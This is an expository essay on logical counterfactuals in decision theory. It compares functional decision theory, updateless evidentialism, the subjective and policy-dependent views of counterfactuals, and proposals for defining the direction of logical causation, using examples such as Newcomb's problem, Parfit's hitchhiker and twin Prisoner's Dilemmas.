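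An agent who follows functional decision theory represents the output of her decision function as a node in a graph. Arrows run from this node to her act and to the prediction, because the predictor has an accurate model of the function. If she sets the node to "one box", the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, and her expected utility is $990,000. If she sets it to "two boxes", the probability is 0.01 and her expected utility is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box.

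Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule like this:

```
FDT(P, G, x) = argmax  E( V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) )
                 a
```

P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for her graph, and x for what she has observed. V is the utility of the outcome, E is its expected value, and *a* is an action. The expression inside the do-operator names a node in her model. That node represents an output, which she can refer to by name before she has worked it out.

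Yudkowsky and Soares borrow the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between a word as a type and its tokens, the individual occurrences of the word on a page. A causal decision theorist changes one token of her decision, while a functional decision theorist changes the type and so changes every token at once.

*Operationalizing FDT* gives an example of how much this can matter. Someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each copy can press a green button or do nothing. If at least two copies press, the agent gets $1,000, but each press costs $1. An agent that intervenes on its algorithm's output supposes either that all three copies press, which earns $997, or that none do, which earns nothing, so it presses.

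An agent that considers changing only its own physical act doesn't press. If it expects the other two copies to press, pressing wastes a dollar, and if it expects neither to press, pressing wins nothing. Its press would help only if exactly one of the other copies pressed, which can't happen because the copies always do the same thing. An evidentialist also presses the button, so the example counts against ordinary causal decision theory but not against evidentialism.

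Causal decision theorists object that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking one, whatever is in the opaque box. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison changes the act while holding the decision function's output fixed. They liken it to imagining that a working calculator displays 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048, although the sum is still 7,336. The reply seems fair, but it doesn't explain how to imagine the sum itself being 3,159, which is roughly what a logi-causalist has to do.

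To avoid this problem, the agent could ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, which is at least logically possible. Yudkowsky and Soares considered this and found that it doesn't help, because the predictor has modelled the function she really uses. For the prediction to change, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts her real function predicts it as if it behaved like the substitute. This again requires her to suppose that a fixed function has an output it doesn't have.

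They wanted an operation that could take any logical sentence and describe the world as it would be if the sentence were true. They couldn't define one, so their theory takes the graph as given. They call working out such graphs perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory. According to Arbital's introduction, the graphs of timeless decision theory may also be unable to represent anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places.

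Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false. This example arguably helps the evidentialist more. Nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, so mathematicians who suppose it false are supposing something they think might be the case, as an evidentialist does with her own output. Yudkowsky and Soares give a better example for the logi-causalist elsewhere, when they say that elliptic curves would have different properties if Fermat's last theorem, which mathematicians have proved, were false.

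### What the logical node adds

Unlike an ordinary causal decision theorist, an agent that follows functional decision theory is updateless and intervenes on a logical fact. MacDermott and colleagues separate the effects of these two differences. Their graphs have one node for the agent's decision and another for its decision rule, which specifies what the agent will do for each possible observation.

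The first example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see the million before it chooses. The predictor put the million there if and only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. An updateless agent with an ordinary causal graph leaves the $1,000 behind without needing logical causation, because the prediction depends physically on its decision rule.

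The result is different in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin with identical source code. An agent defects, even if it is updateless, when it imagines a change only to its own compiled program. An agent cooperates if it imagines the source code compiling differently everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues call this wider change an intervention on a logical variable.

In their graph, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the twin's. They note that the two rules could also be seen as causing each other, and say they chose this direction because they model the situation from one agent's point of view. The twin would presumably draw the arrow the other way. This is reasonable for a tool for making choices, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that the direction belongs to the logical facts themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by drawing a single node for the shared function,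 with arrows to both players.

MacDermott and colleagues also ask how an agent could learn what its graph should look like. We can learn an action's causal effects by assigning it at random to similar agents and observing the results. No such experiment is known for logical interventions, even in principle. An updateless evidentialist doesn't need one, because she uses only correlations she can observe. They add that her choices seem to differ from those of functional decision theory only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, and conclude that her theory is probably an adequate substitute.

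### Direction in arithmetic

Hebbar's case for logical causation starts from an intuition that the relation between some logical facts has a direction. In Newcomb's problem, "my algorithm takes one box" seems to cause "the predictor puts a million dollars in the box", and the reverse seems wrong.

Hebbar's other example involves no agents. He says that an equation causes the fact that there are exactly two cases in which a positive power of 3 and a positive power of 5 are 2 apart (3 and 5, and 27 and 25), not the other way around. The equation is missing from circulating copies of the post, but it was presumably 3³ − 5² = 2.

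Intuitively, there are two cases partly because 27 and 25 are 2 apart, and it would be odd to say the reverse. If we suppose that 27 and 25 are not 2 apart, and change nothing else, one case is left. But if we suppose that there is only one case, we can't tell whether to give up the pair 27 and 25 or the pair 3 and 5.

Each fact still gives information about the other, as with the barometer and the air pressure. Someone who has found only the pair 3 and 5, then learns from a reliable friend that there are exactly two cases, will look for the other one. An evidentialist can accept that mathematical explanations have a direction and still deny that this matters for choosing. She rejects the further step of ignoring evidence that runs against that direction. Hebbar's two examples don't support that step by themselves. He also has to say what the direction consists in, and he offers several proposals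 based on conditional independence.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Even with a graph, a logi-causalist has to decide what the do-operator does to facts the agent already knows. *Operationalizing FDT* examines this using a problem that originated with the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take him to town if he will pay her once they arrive. Nothing can force him to pay then, but she is very good at reading people and takes him only if she expects him to pay. Hebbar sets the value of rescue at 1,000 and the cost of paying at 1.

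The traveller is now in town and has to decide whether to pay. In the logical graph, his choice is the node "my algorithm pays in town". One arrow runs from this node to the driver's prediction, and another runs from the prediction to "I am in town". So the traveller already knows a fact downstream of his choice.

With physical causes this can't happen, because whatever is downstream of an action is still in the future. Two definitions of the do-operator therefore give the same answer. On one definition, the agent cuts the arrows into the action and then conditions on the action having a certain value. On the other, he also forgets the values of all downstream nodes before conditioning. In a logical graph these definitions can give different answers. Hebbar adds the option of not cutting the arrows, which makes four possible operators.

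Suppose the traveller keeps the knowledge that he is in town. If his algorithm pays, he has been rescued and has paid, which is worth 999. If it doesn't pay, he is still in town, so he concludes that the driver misjudged him. That outcome is worth 1,000, so he refuses to pay.

Now suppose he forgets he is in town. He then pays. If his algorithm outputs "pay", the driver expects this and rescues him, and he again gets 999. If it doesn't, she leaves him in the desert and he gets 0.

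| | Keeps "I am in town" | Forgets "I am in town" |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the arrows into his choice | Paying 999, refusing 1,000: refuses | Paying 999, refusing 0: pays |
| Leaves the arrows in place | Paying 999, refusing 1,000: refuses | Paying 999, refusing 0: pays |

The two rows are the same. The arrows into the choice come from whatever shaped the traveller's algorithm, such as his upbringing, and in this problem those facts affect his payoff only through the choice. Cutting the arrows therefore changes nothing, so all of the difference comes from forgetting.

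The driver doesn't have to predict perfectly. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, she is right 99% of the time. With Hebbar's payoffs, a traveller who forgets would then value paying at 0.99 × 999, or about 989, and refusing at 0.01 × 1,000, or 10. He would pay as long as the driver was right just over half the time.

The bottom left cell of the table is ordinary evidential decision theory, and the bottom right is the variant with "logicausal un-updating". An agent who uses this variant has to know which facts are downstream of his choice in order to forget them, so he needs the logi-causalist's directed structure even though he never intervenes on it. An evidentialist who is updateless in Dai's way pays without using that structure. Agents in the left column can also pay if they committed to it beforehand.

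In functional decision theory the forgetting works slightly differently. What the agent sees determines which node it intervenes on, in this case the output of its decision function on seeing the town. It then recalculates everything downstream, including whether it is in town. The traveller in Arbital's account, already safe in town, concludes that if he hadn't chosen to pay, he would have died in the desert.

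This sounds strange, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that many people find the same reasoning unacceptable when the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. They answer that agents who reason this way are the ones who get rescued and find the boxes full. They also argue that if it is rational to commit to an action in advance, it is rational to act as though one had committed. Both arguments support being updateless, and an updateless evidentialist can use them too.

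Forgetting downstream facts doesn't make an agent fully updateless. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a digit of π instead of a coin. The digit doesn't depend on what the agent chooses, so the agent doesn't forget it. Hebbar says an agent using his version of functional decision theory refuses to pay here, unless it adds a separate commitment.

His full proposal also forbids all updating on observations, because updating can lead to double counting, a problem that evidentialists face too. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember any earlier waking. If she thinks tails is twice as likely because it involves more wakings, and also counts her bet as winning on both wakings, she counts the second waking twice and accepts odds of 4 to 1. Hebbar calls the ban on updating unfortunate,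 partly because it forces an arbitrary distinction between working out a sum in one's head and reading the answer from a calculator.

Cutting the arrows does matter in other problems. In a logical version of blackmail, an agent who forgets and cuts refuses to pay, while one who forgets without cutting pays. Hebbar also expects the agent who doesn't cut to be more willing to cooperate with distant agents whose reasoning merely correlates with its own. He is unsure which of the two operators to prefer.

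### The right reason

An updateless evidentialist takes one box, cooperates with her twin and pays the driver without a theory of logical causation. Hebbar asks why anyone should develop one. He answers that a decision theory should give the right answer "for the right reason", by formalising our true reasons for believing, on reflection, that a decision is correct.

Hebbar applies his point to causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist who expects to play against her twin can get the better result by committing now to cooperate. Hebbar doesn't think this commitment is the true reason to cooperate. If it were, an agent who forgot to commit would be right to defect, which doesn't seem sensible to him.

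The same test applies to evidentialism. Suppose an agent could burn $10 and thereby get excellent evidence that she won't die soon. A logi-causalist refuses because burning the money does nothing to keep her alive. An updateless evidentialist may also refuse, but on the grounds that she would have wanted to commit herself to refusing earlier, when she knew less. Many people will find the logi-causalist's explanation closer to their own. It is also simpler, since it doesn't depend on what the agent would have wanted when she knew less.

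The hitchhiker case is less clear. One can say that the traveller should pay because otherwise the driver wouldn't have brought him to town, or that he should pay only because he committed, or would have committed, to paying. Hebbar treats both views as defensible.

One commenter saw a tension in his method. The commenter argued that if the reasons are what matter, we should ask directly what it means for a decision to have good consequences in the relevant sense, rather than check whether each theory's answers to a list of puzzles feel right. Intuitions about puzzles could still be evidence about reasons, but only if people can tell why an answer feels right, which is harder than knowing that it does.

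Hebbar says he is "very uncertain" whether his intuitions are more evidential or logicausal. In his procedure for the do-operator, readers who prefer the evidential variant can leave the incoming arrows uncut.

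## Views that deny a single correct logical counterfactual

Evidentialists and logi-causalists each have a general method for supposing that an algorithm produces a certain output. Some critics doubt that any such method is the correct one. They think counterfactuals are partly up to the agent, or that the agent should ask a different question.

### Coherence as the only rule

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski attributes the most permissive of these views to Eisenstat. Demski was sceptical of appeals to logical causality for a long time because he couldn't see how anyone would identify the correct counterfactuals. He gradually realised that Eisenstat didn't think anyone needed to identify them.

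Demski compares the subjective theory of counterfactuals to probability theory. The inventors of probability theory found a few rules that all coherent beliefs obey, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, and left the rest to the believer. They would have been wrong to try to settle what everybody ought to believe in every situation. On the subjective theory, we should likewise look for a few coherence rules and accept any counterfactual beliefs that satisfy them.

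Demski calls a minimal version of this theory "permissive CDT", using "CDT" for any decision theory based on counterfactuals. It has a basic conditional, C(A|B), which means that A would be true if B were. The agent doesn't calculate it from probabilities or read it off a graph. The main axiom is:

```
C(A|B) and B together imply A
```

Suppose the opaque box would be full if the agent took one box. If the agent does take one box, then the box is full. Demski allows further axioms, as long as they are weak enough that an agent can still coherently take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

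The earlier Newcomb table shows how much freedom this leaves. Assume also that exactly one of "the box would be full" and "the box would be empty" is true for each option. With probability 0.36 the agent takes one box and finds it full, so "if I took one box, it would be full" is true. With probability 0.04 it takes one box and finds it empty, so the counterfactual is false. In the remaining 60% of cases the agent takes both boxes, and the axiom doesn't say whether the counterfactual is true. Its probability can therefore be anything from 0.36 to 0.96. The same reasoning gives the limits for taking both boxes:

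| | Probability that the opaque box would be full | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| If I took one box | 0.36 to 0.96 | $3.60 to $9.60 |
| If I took both boxes | 0.12 to 0.52 | $2.20 to $6.20 |

These limits allow the evidentialist's probabilities, 0.9 and 0.2, and also the 0.48 that an agent uses for both options if it holds the prediction fixed. Two agents with identical beliefs about what will happen can therefore choose differently without breaking the axiom.

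The limits on an action's counterfactual probabilities tighten as the agent becomes more likely to take that action. If the agent is certain to take both boxes, its counterfactual probability for that option has to match what it expects to find, while its probability for the other option can be anything from 0 to 1. An agent can therefore test a counterfactual by taking the action. Demski doesn't want to force the agent to run such tests at random, because it would then eventually press a button that destroyed the world if it had one. Under permissive CDT, the agent experiments only when the information seems worth what it gives up to get it.

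Demski's Dutch book is an awkward objection to this theory because the theory's only standard is coherence, and the sure loss suggests that coherence requires more than the axiom does. According to Demski, Eisenstat accepted the argument, and the two now mostly agree on a version of the subjective theory with stricter, more evidential constraints. Demski also suspects that an agent following permissive CDT would want to rewrite itself if it expected to face problems like Newcomb's, though he hasn't proved it.

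The Dutch book argument doesn't constrain actions that the agent is certain it won't take. The subjective theory still allows different counterfactuals for those actions, and Demski uses this freedom in his own hybrid theory.

### A robot that reads its own code

Jessica Taylor (2020), in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, proposes doing without logical counterfactuals. She imagines a robot that learns its source code is A and then chooses one of two actions. Suppose it comes to a fork where the left path leads to $10 and the right path to $5, and it goes left. Later it runs A on a record of everything it had seen up to the fork, and A outputs "left".

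At the fork, the robot felt that it could go right. If it was correct, there is a possible world in which A outputs "right" on the same input, and this world is contradictory. Taylor complains that nobody has given a good account of such worlds, and she doubts that anyone can, because anyone who reasons about one for long enough will reach the contradiction.

Her first alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, which denies that there is any fact about what would have happened if the robot had gone right. On this view, there are only the actions the robot takes and the observations it makes. While deliberating, the robot doesn't know which way it will go, so it can consider material conditionals, which use the "if" of plain logical implication. From what it knows about the paths, it can work out "if I go left, I get $10" and "if I go right, I get $5", so it goes left.

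Once the robot has run A and knows that it went left, every material conditional that begins "if I went right" is true, including "if I went right, I got a million dollars". Before then, the robot had two options only in the sense that it hadn't finished running A.

Taylor's main worry about nonrealism is that it makes choices hard to judge from outside. An engineer who ran A in advance already knows that the robot will go left. For her, all the conditionals about going right are trivially true, so she can't use them to decide whether going left is wise. The problem seems less serious than Taylor suggests, because the engineer can ask what the robot had worked out when it chose. People usually judge each other's decisions in this way.

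The conditionals cause more trouble for the robot itself. Taylor points out that if the robot became sure too early that it would go right, it could infer that going left would be terrible and go right for that reason. She adds that a nonrealist agent naturally updates on what it has seen, so it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

In a reply to Taylor, Demski thinks a nonrealist should use conditional beliefs instead of material conditionals. The robot would then calculate how much money it expects given that it goes right, as an evidentialist does. Nonrealism would differ from evidentialism mainly in denying that there are counterfactual facts. Evidentialists don't need to believe in such facts, but most of their arguments don't depend on rejecting them.

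### Different choice, different code

By the time she wrote the post, Taylor had come to prefer her second alternative, which she calls policy-dependent source code. Source code is one way of implementing a policy, and the same code can't implement two different policies. So if the robot had read that its code was A and then gone right, its code would have been some other program, perhaps B, and the robot would have read "B" instead.

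On this view, the robot makes a mistake when it asks what would have happened if it had read "A" and then gone right, because it holds the code fixed while changing something the code determines. If it changes the code too, it can imagine a consistent world. In that world, the programmers wrote B, so something about them or their circumstances was different. Taylor expects these differences to trace back to different initial conditions, laws of physics or random events.

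On Taylor's view, what the robot sees now depends on what it would do later. Models of agents usually assume that observations depend only on earlier actions, and Taylor admits that her view is harder to work with because it drops this assumption. She also concedes that the alternative code is underdetermined. Many programs would send the robot right, and which one we imagine often doesn't matter but sometimes does.

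Demski objects that the most plausible of these worlds may be irrelevant to the choice. Suppose the robot has come to the same kind of fork many times and has always found $10 on the left and $5 on the right. A program that goes right despite this experience is strange. The most likely world in which somebody wrote it might be one where such forks are rare and the right path usually leads to $100. The robot would then go right because of what is true in that other world.

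Demski makes this more specific by imagining programs with a built-in exception that makes them go right whenever they have gone right too rarely. If about a tenth of the worlds that produced such programs were far more rewarding than ours, the robot might never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. Demski says the outcome is far from obvious and that he is "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent might reason.

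Taylor replies that logical counterfactuals are even stranger. If the robot's code is designed to maximise its winnings, a logi-causalist has to imagine that a correct calculation of the best path comes out as "right", and it is easier to imagine that the robot isn't a perfect maximiser. She grants that the worlds in her own account may still be problematically strange. She expects her view to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory, because both treat the kind of agent one is as depending on one's policy.

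Her reply shows that her worlds are more plausible than impossible ones, but not that they are good guides to action, which was Demski's concern. One commenter suggested keeping her worlds close to ours by making the alternative program exactly like A except that it goes right in this one situation. Taylor accepts this as one way of applying her view. It avoids most of the differences Demski worries about, but it brings back the logi-causalist's problem of deciding whether to also edit a slightly different program run by another robot.

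### Graphs as modelling devices

Others keep the logical graphs but deny that there is a single correct one. A commenter on *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* thinks Kollin, who gives each distinct algorithm its own node, takes the supposed rules for logical nodes too seriously. People add such nodes to a causal model to get a practical picture of what happens when they make a decision, or when they run programs whose details they would rather leave out. According to the commenter, agents who care about different things may therefore use different models, and nobody has to derive the nodes from the history of the agent's software.

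Chris Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, reaches a similar position, except that the models differ because of what agents know rather than what they care about. In one of his examples, a predictor knows that two people will each choose the first of two options if told either that the other person will choose it or that the other person's choice will match their own. If the predictor tells each person a different one of these facts, the person told the first treats the other's choice as fixed, while the person told the second treats it as depending on her own. They disagree about whether their choices are linked, although neither has been told anything false.

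Leong proposes building counterfactuals only from consistent worlds. If an agent's knowledge leaves just one action possible, we erase some of that knowledge until more than one action is possible. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, only an agent who takes one box can see the million. We therefore erase the agent's decision and the sight of the million, and compare the agents who are then possible. Those who take one box get $1,000,000 and those who take both get $1,000, so taking one box is better.

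This resembles Hebbar's forgetting, and it raises the question of how much to forget. Leong imagines that the agent will later choose between $1,000 and $2,000 if it takes one box, or between nothing and $10 million if it takes both. If we erase everything about how it decides, we no longer know which later option it will pick, so neither first choice has a definite value. Leong therefore compares policies that cover all the choices. But he has no general rule for what to erase, and when he describes his method as replacing the agent's function with a similar one, he doesn't say how the two must be similar.

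If a graph has to fit the agent's beliefs about what will actually happen, then an obvious objection to the modelling-device view, that agents who choose their graphs freely can justify any recommendation, is too strong. A graph that fits the Newcomb table, even one with hidden common causes, is subject to the same limits as the subjective theory. If we swap the prizes, so that the transparent box contains $10 and the opaque box at most $1, taking one box is worth at most $0.96 and taking both is worth at least $10.12, so taking both is better on every graph that fits the table.

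With the original prizes, however, the two ranges of expected value overlap. Which choice has the higher expected value depends on the graph, even among graphs that fit the agent's beliefs equally well. The objection therefore succeeds in the sort of case that evidentialists and logi-causalists argue about.

A defender who says that we should choose the most useful graph needs to explain what "useful" means. It can mean that agents who use the graph tend to do well, which an evidentialist would count in its favour, or that an agent would do better by using it, which is another counterfactual. We can't decide between these meanings by consulting the graph. *Operationalizing FDT* gives a mild example of the difficulty. Hebbar says that we must choose the forgetting version of the do-operator if we want to pay in Parfit's hitchhiker. That is fair if we have other reasons to think the traveller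 should pay. But if we chose the operator because it recommends paying, its recommendation isn't a further reason to pay.

### Price's account of causation

The philosopher Huw Price thinks that ordinary causation involves a similar choice. Causal decision theorists usually assume that causal facts come first and guide a rational agent. Price (2011) reverses this order in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*. On his account, part of what causation means is that beliefs about it guide the conditional credences an evidentialist uses. Roughly, if an agent deliberating about A should treat doing A as evidence for B, then A counts as a cause of B.

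Price models his account of causation on Lewis's account of chance. Lewis thought that nothing deserves the name "chance" unless knowing about it could constrain how confident a rational person should be. Price thinks that nothing deserves the name "causation" unless it has a similar connection to rational choice. Otherwise, he argues, it would be a mystery why people should care about causes when deciding what to do.

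Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, develop the argument with an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill. After months of this, he still can't find an ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to go on saying it, even though the envelope was sealed the day before. Price and Liu charge the man two pence for each "Click!", which turns the example into a version of Newcomb's problem.

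A causal decision theorist will say that the man is wasting his money because causes can't come after their effects. Price and Liu ask why a rule about the order of events should govern his choices when people who ignore it receive fewer bills. If she answers that causes are whatever it is rational to act on, she has to settle what is rational before she can say what causes what, so she can no longer use causal facts to show that saying "Click!" is irrational.

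They make the same argument about counterfactuals. She may say that if he had kept quiet, the envelope would still have contained no bill and he would have saved two pence. But he can answer that if he had kept quiet, somebody would have sent him a bill. Appealing to ordinary usage doesn't help her much, since she would still have to explain why it should guide his choice in such an unusual case.

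Price and Liu don't count every correlation as causal. In their version of the smoking lesion problem, where a gene replaces the lesion, giving up smoking to reduce one's risk doesn't count as a cause of good health, because the reason for doing so screens off the gene, as in the tickle defence.

Price anticipates the objection that this is "little more than a verbal trick", since calling the prediction an effect of the choice doesn't make it rational to take one box if it wasn't rational before. Price and Liu partly accept this. They say it makes no practical difference whether we call the link in Newcomb's problem causal or treat the problem as an exception to causal decision theory, since one should take one box either way. Their case rests mainly on the claim that agents who take one box get rich, and that two-boxers can't explain this away without relying on disputed counterfactuals.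 A two-boxer can reply that getting rich isn't proof of rationality when somebody is rewarding a particular kind of person. Price and Liu show that she can't defend her view without assuming some account of counterfactuals, but they also assume that getting rich is what matters.

Price and Liu write about ordinary causation, and neither paper applies the proposal to logical facts. Price says only that much of his discussion could probably be rephrased in terms of counterfactuals, and he doesn't defend that claim. The rest of this paragraph is therefore an inference. If the proposal held for logical facts, "my algorithm's output causes that program's output" would mean roughly that, while I deliberate, I should treat my output as evidence about the other program's. Logi-causalists could still talk about logical causation, but they would always choose as evidentialists do. A logi-causalist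 who wants to ignore some of the evidence her output provides would have to reject the proposal.

It would also make logical causation relative to whoever is deliberating. Each of two twins could correctly regard its own output as the cause of the other's, which would explain why MacDermott and colleagues could draw the arrow from whichever agent they were modelling. The proposal fits Hebbar's arithmetic example less well. He thinks the equation about 27 and 25 causes the fact about how many such pairs there are, but nobody deliberates about whether to make 27 and 25 differ by 2. If that example has a direction, the direction does not come from an agent's point of view.

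## Can the direction of logical causation be defined?

A logi-causalist has to know which way the logical arrows point before she can cut those into her output or forget what is downstream of it. Kollin and Hebbar have each suggested a possible definition of this direction, and tools from theories of ordinary causation might also help.

### The order of proof

The simplest suggestion, from Kollin's *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, is that, very roughly, A logically causes B if someone proving things reaches A before B and uses A to prove B. Hebbar's arithmetic example fits this well, because anyone counting the pairs of a power of 3 and a power of 5 that differ by 2 has to check 27 and 25 before reaching the total.

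The direction of logical causation is hard to define because mathematicians can often prove each of two statements from the other. Given the rest of Euclid's axioms, the parallel postulate and Pythagoras's theorem each imply the other. Schoolbooks derive the theorem from the postulate because Euclid made the postulate an axiom, but he could have made the theorem an axiom instead and derived the postulate from it.

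We could fix the order by choosing some axioms and a program that lists their consequences, starting with those that have the shortest proofs. This would always give an answer, but the answer would change with the axioms, and it is hard to see why a choice in Newcomb's problem should depend on them. It also wouldn't help when a predictor runs a copy of the agent's code, because someone can run either copy first and infer the other's output. A logi-causalist will say that the two outputs are a single fact and need only one node. That seems right for exact copies, but then the order of proof doesn't affect the answer.

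Philosophers have a better-developed notion of direction among facts that couldn't have been otherwise. One fact grounds another if the second holds in virtue of the first. The set whose only member is Socrates exists because Socrates does, and not the reverse, although neither could exist without the other. Jonathan Schaffer models grounding with the kind of equations that Pearl uses for causes, and Alastair Wilson counts grounding as a type of causation. Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley use similar equations to ask what would change if mathematics were different. For example, some cicadas have a 13-year life cycle, which may help them avoid predators with shorter cycles, and one can ask what would happen to these cicadas if 13 weren't prime.

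This work makes it easier to defend drawing arrows between necessary facts. It helps less with deciding where the arrows go, since whoever writes the equations must first decide what explains what. And if two programs reach the same answer by different methods, neither output seems to hold because of the other.

### Reading the arrows from probabilities

In *Operationalizing FDT*, Hebbar proposes to infer the logical graph, including the direction of its arrows, from the agent's probabilities for combinations of logical facts, much as statisticians infer ordinary causal graphs from data. This relies on a principle that Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) state in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*: once we know all the direct causes of something, we learn nothing more about it from things it doesn't affect. For example, a farmer who knows the air pressure learns nothing more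 about the storm from the barometer.

An invented example, which none of these authors uses, shows what the method can and can't do. Let X be "the trillion-trillionth decimal digit of π is even", and let Y be the same statement about the number *e*. Nobody has computed either digit, and they have no known connection, so a sensible reasoner gives each statement a credence of 1/2 and treats them as independent. Now add a third statement, Z, which is either "X and Y" or "exactly one of X and Y". The table gives the reasoner's credence in X as she learns more:

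| What the reasoner has learned | Z is "X and Y" | Z is "exactly one of X and Y" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Y is true | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Z is false | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Z is false and Y is true | 0 | 1 |

In the middle column, X and Y are independent, each is correlated with Z, and they become correlated with each other once the reasoner knows that Z is false. Two arrows can produce this pattern only if they run from X to Z and from Y to Z. If Z caused both X and Y, or lay between them in a causal chain, learning Y would change the credence in X. So Z, the statement "X and Y", is downstream of both X and Y, as most people would expect.

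We could still put Z at the top by adding a third arrow, from X to Y. But when X is true, Y is certain if Z is true and impossible if Z is false, and the probability of Y would have to average exactly 1/2 over these two cases. Janzing and Schölkopf describe a standard rule, called faithfulness, by which we prefer graphs that don't need such coincidences.

In the right-hand column, learning any one of the three statements gives the reasoner no information about either of the others, but any two of them determine the third. Swapping the labels X, Y and Z would leave every number the same, so no causal direction can be derived from numbers like these.

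This result depends on the even odds. Suppose instead that X and Y are the statements that their respective digits are 7s, so that each has a credence of 1/10. Z, "exactly one of X and Y", then has a credence of 0.18, which rises to 0.9 if the reasoner learns X. X and Y are still independent of each other, so Z is downstream again. The credences have changed, but the logical relation between the three statements is the same as before.

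A logi-causalist might dismiss the even odds as a rare exception. The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellations almost never happen if the probabilities are drawn from a continuous range. This defence is weaker for logical facts, because a reasoner often bases her credences on symmetry, which tends to give values like exactly 1/2.

### Choosing the variables

Pearl's method starts from a list of variables that somebody has already chosen. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, objects that this assumes a lot, and that without experiments the method can't handle variables that are functions of one another. Many logical facts are related in this way. His alternative starts from a bare set of possibilities and looks for sets of questions, or "factors", such that each combination of answers picks out exactly one possibility. Roughly, one variable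 comes before another if the factors it depends on are some, but not all, of the factors the other depends on.

X and Y can each be true or false, which gives four possibilities. Besides treating these as a single question with four answers, we can factor them in three ways: into X and Y, into X and "exactly one" (whether exactly one of X and Y is true), or into Y and "exactly one". In the first, "exactly one" comes after X and Y. In the second, Y comes last, and in the third, X does. "X and Y" can't be one of two factors, because it separates one possibility from the other three instead of splitting them evenly. It depends on both factors in all three cases, so it never comes before X or Y.

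The number of possible factorizations grows very fast as statements are added. Four independent yes-or-no statements have 16 possible combinations of answers, and Garrabrant counts 181,880,899,201 ways to factor a set of 16 elements. Anyone looking for the true logical graph has to explain what makes one factorization better than the rest.

*Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (Miao, 2023) defines causal direction without using probabilities. It treats causes as the inputs of a function and effects as its outputs. The asymmetry arises because some functions have no inverse. If we know whether X and Y are true, we can work out whether "X and Y" is true. But if we know that X and "X and Y" are both false, we still can't tell whether Y is true. If the third statement is instead "exactly one of X and Y is true", any two of the statements determine the other, so any of them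 could be the output. Using 7s instead of even digits doesn't change the result here, so this account and Hebbar's give different results for the version with 7s.

### When several graphs fit

Probabilities for only two facts, like those in the earlier Newcomb table, don't determine the direction of causation. A causal decision theorist would add that the graphs that fit these probabilities aren't interchangeable, since they imply different effects of an intervention. Hebbar calls this the biggest obstacle to his proposal. He replies that real causal graphs are very rich, so if one fact doesn't cause another, we can probably find a further dependence that proves it doesn't.

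Newcomb's problem shows how this might work. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the predictor's machine has a fault that makes it predict "two boxes" whatever the agent does. The fault is independent of the agent's output. But if the agent learns that the machine predicted "two boxes", and then that its own output is "one box", it can infer that the machine is faulty. This is the pattern of "X and Y", with the prediction in the place of Z, so the prediction isn't upstream of the output.

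A hidden common cause, such as the programmer's habits, could produce the same pattern. To rule this out, the agent can consider a step in its own calculation, such as a sum it hasn't yet worked out that affects its output. If the predictor runs the agent's code, learning the sum will change the probability of the prediction, but once the agent also learns its output, the sum will be irrelevant. If the predictor only looks up who wrote the agent, learning the sum won't change that probability, provided the sum is unrelated to the programmer's habits.

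Conditional independence can therefore distinguish the logi-causalist's clearest case from her hard one, which is probably the best result any of these definitions achieves. But this result is somewhat fragile. If the fault reversed the prediction, and the agent gave each of its outputs a credence of exactly 1/2, the output and the prediction would be interchangeable, for the same reason as with "exactly one".

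Hebbar's own procedure begins with an intuitive guess at the graph. The agent checks this graph against its credences and revises it until the two match. Hebbar says a proper formalisation would not need the guess. Until there is one, if several graphs pass the check, the agent's choice between them depends on the initial guess.

### Forgetting what one knows

An agent can infer causal arrows from probabilities only between facts that are still uncertain. Once someone has computed both digits, X, Y and Z all have a probability of 0 or 1, and learning one can't change the probabilities of the others. Hebbar therefore wants to rewind the agent's model of the world to a time before the agent knew the answers, or to erase the arguments that led to them. He has no specific proposal, and expects any practical method might be "janky".

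This differs from the forgetting that makes the hitchhiker pay, because the hitchhiker uses the graph to decide what to forget, while here the agent has to forget in order to draw the graph. It must forget the answers but remember how the facts bear on each other, which is hard for simple facts. Someone who forgets that 27 and 25 differ by 2 will work it out again at once, unless they also forget how to subtract, and then they will no longer see how the fact bears on anything else.

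A logical inductor offers one way to rewind, because its prices change from day to day and we can use the prices from a day before it settled the facts. But we have to choose the day. If it is too early, the prices may not yet reflect that Z is related to X and Y, and if it is too late, the inductor will already have settled all three. There may be a good period in between, but the guarantees for logical inductors concern the long run, so they don't ensure that the prices on any particular day will show a clear pattern.

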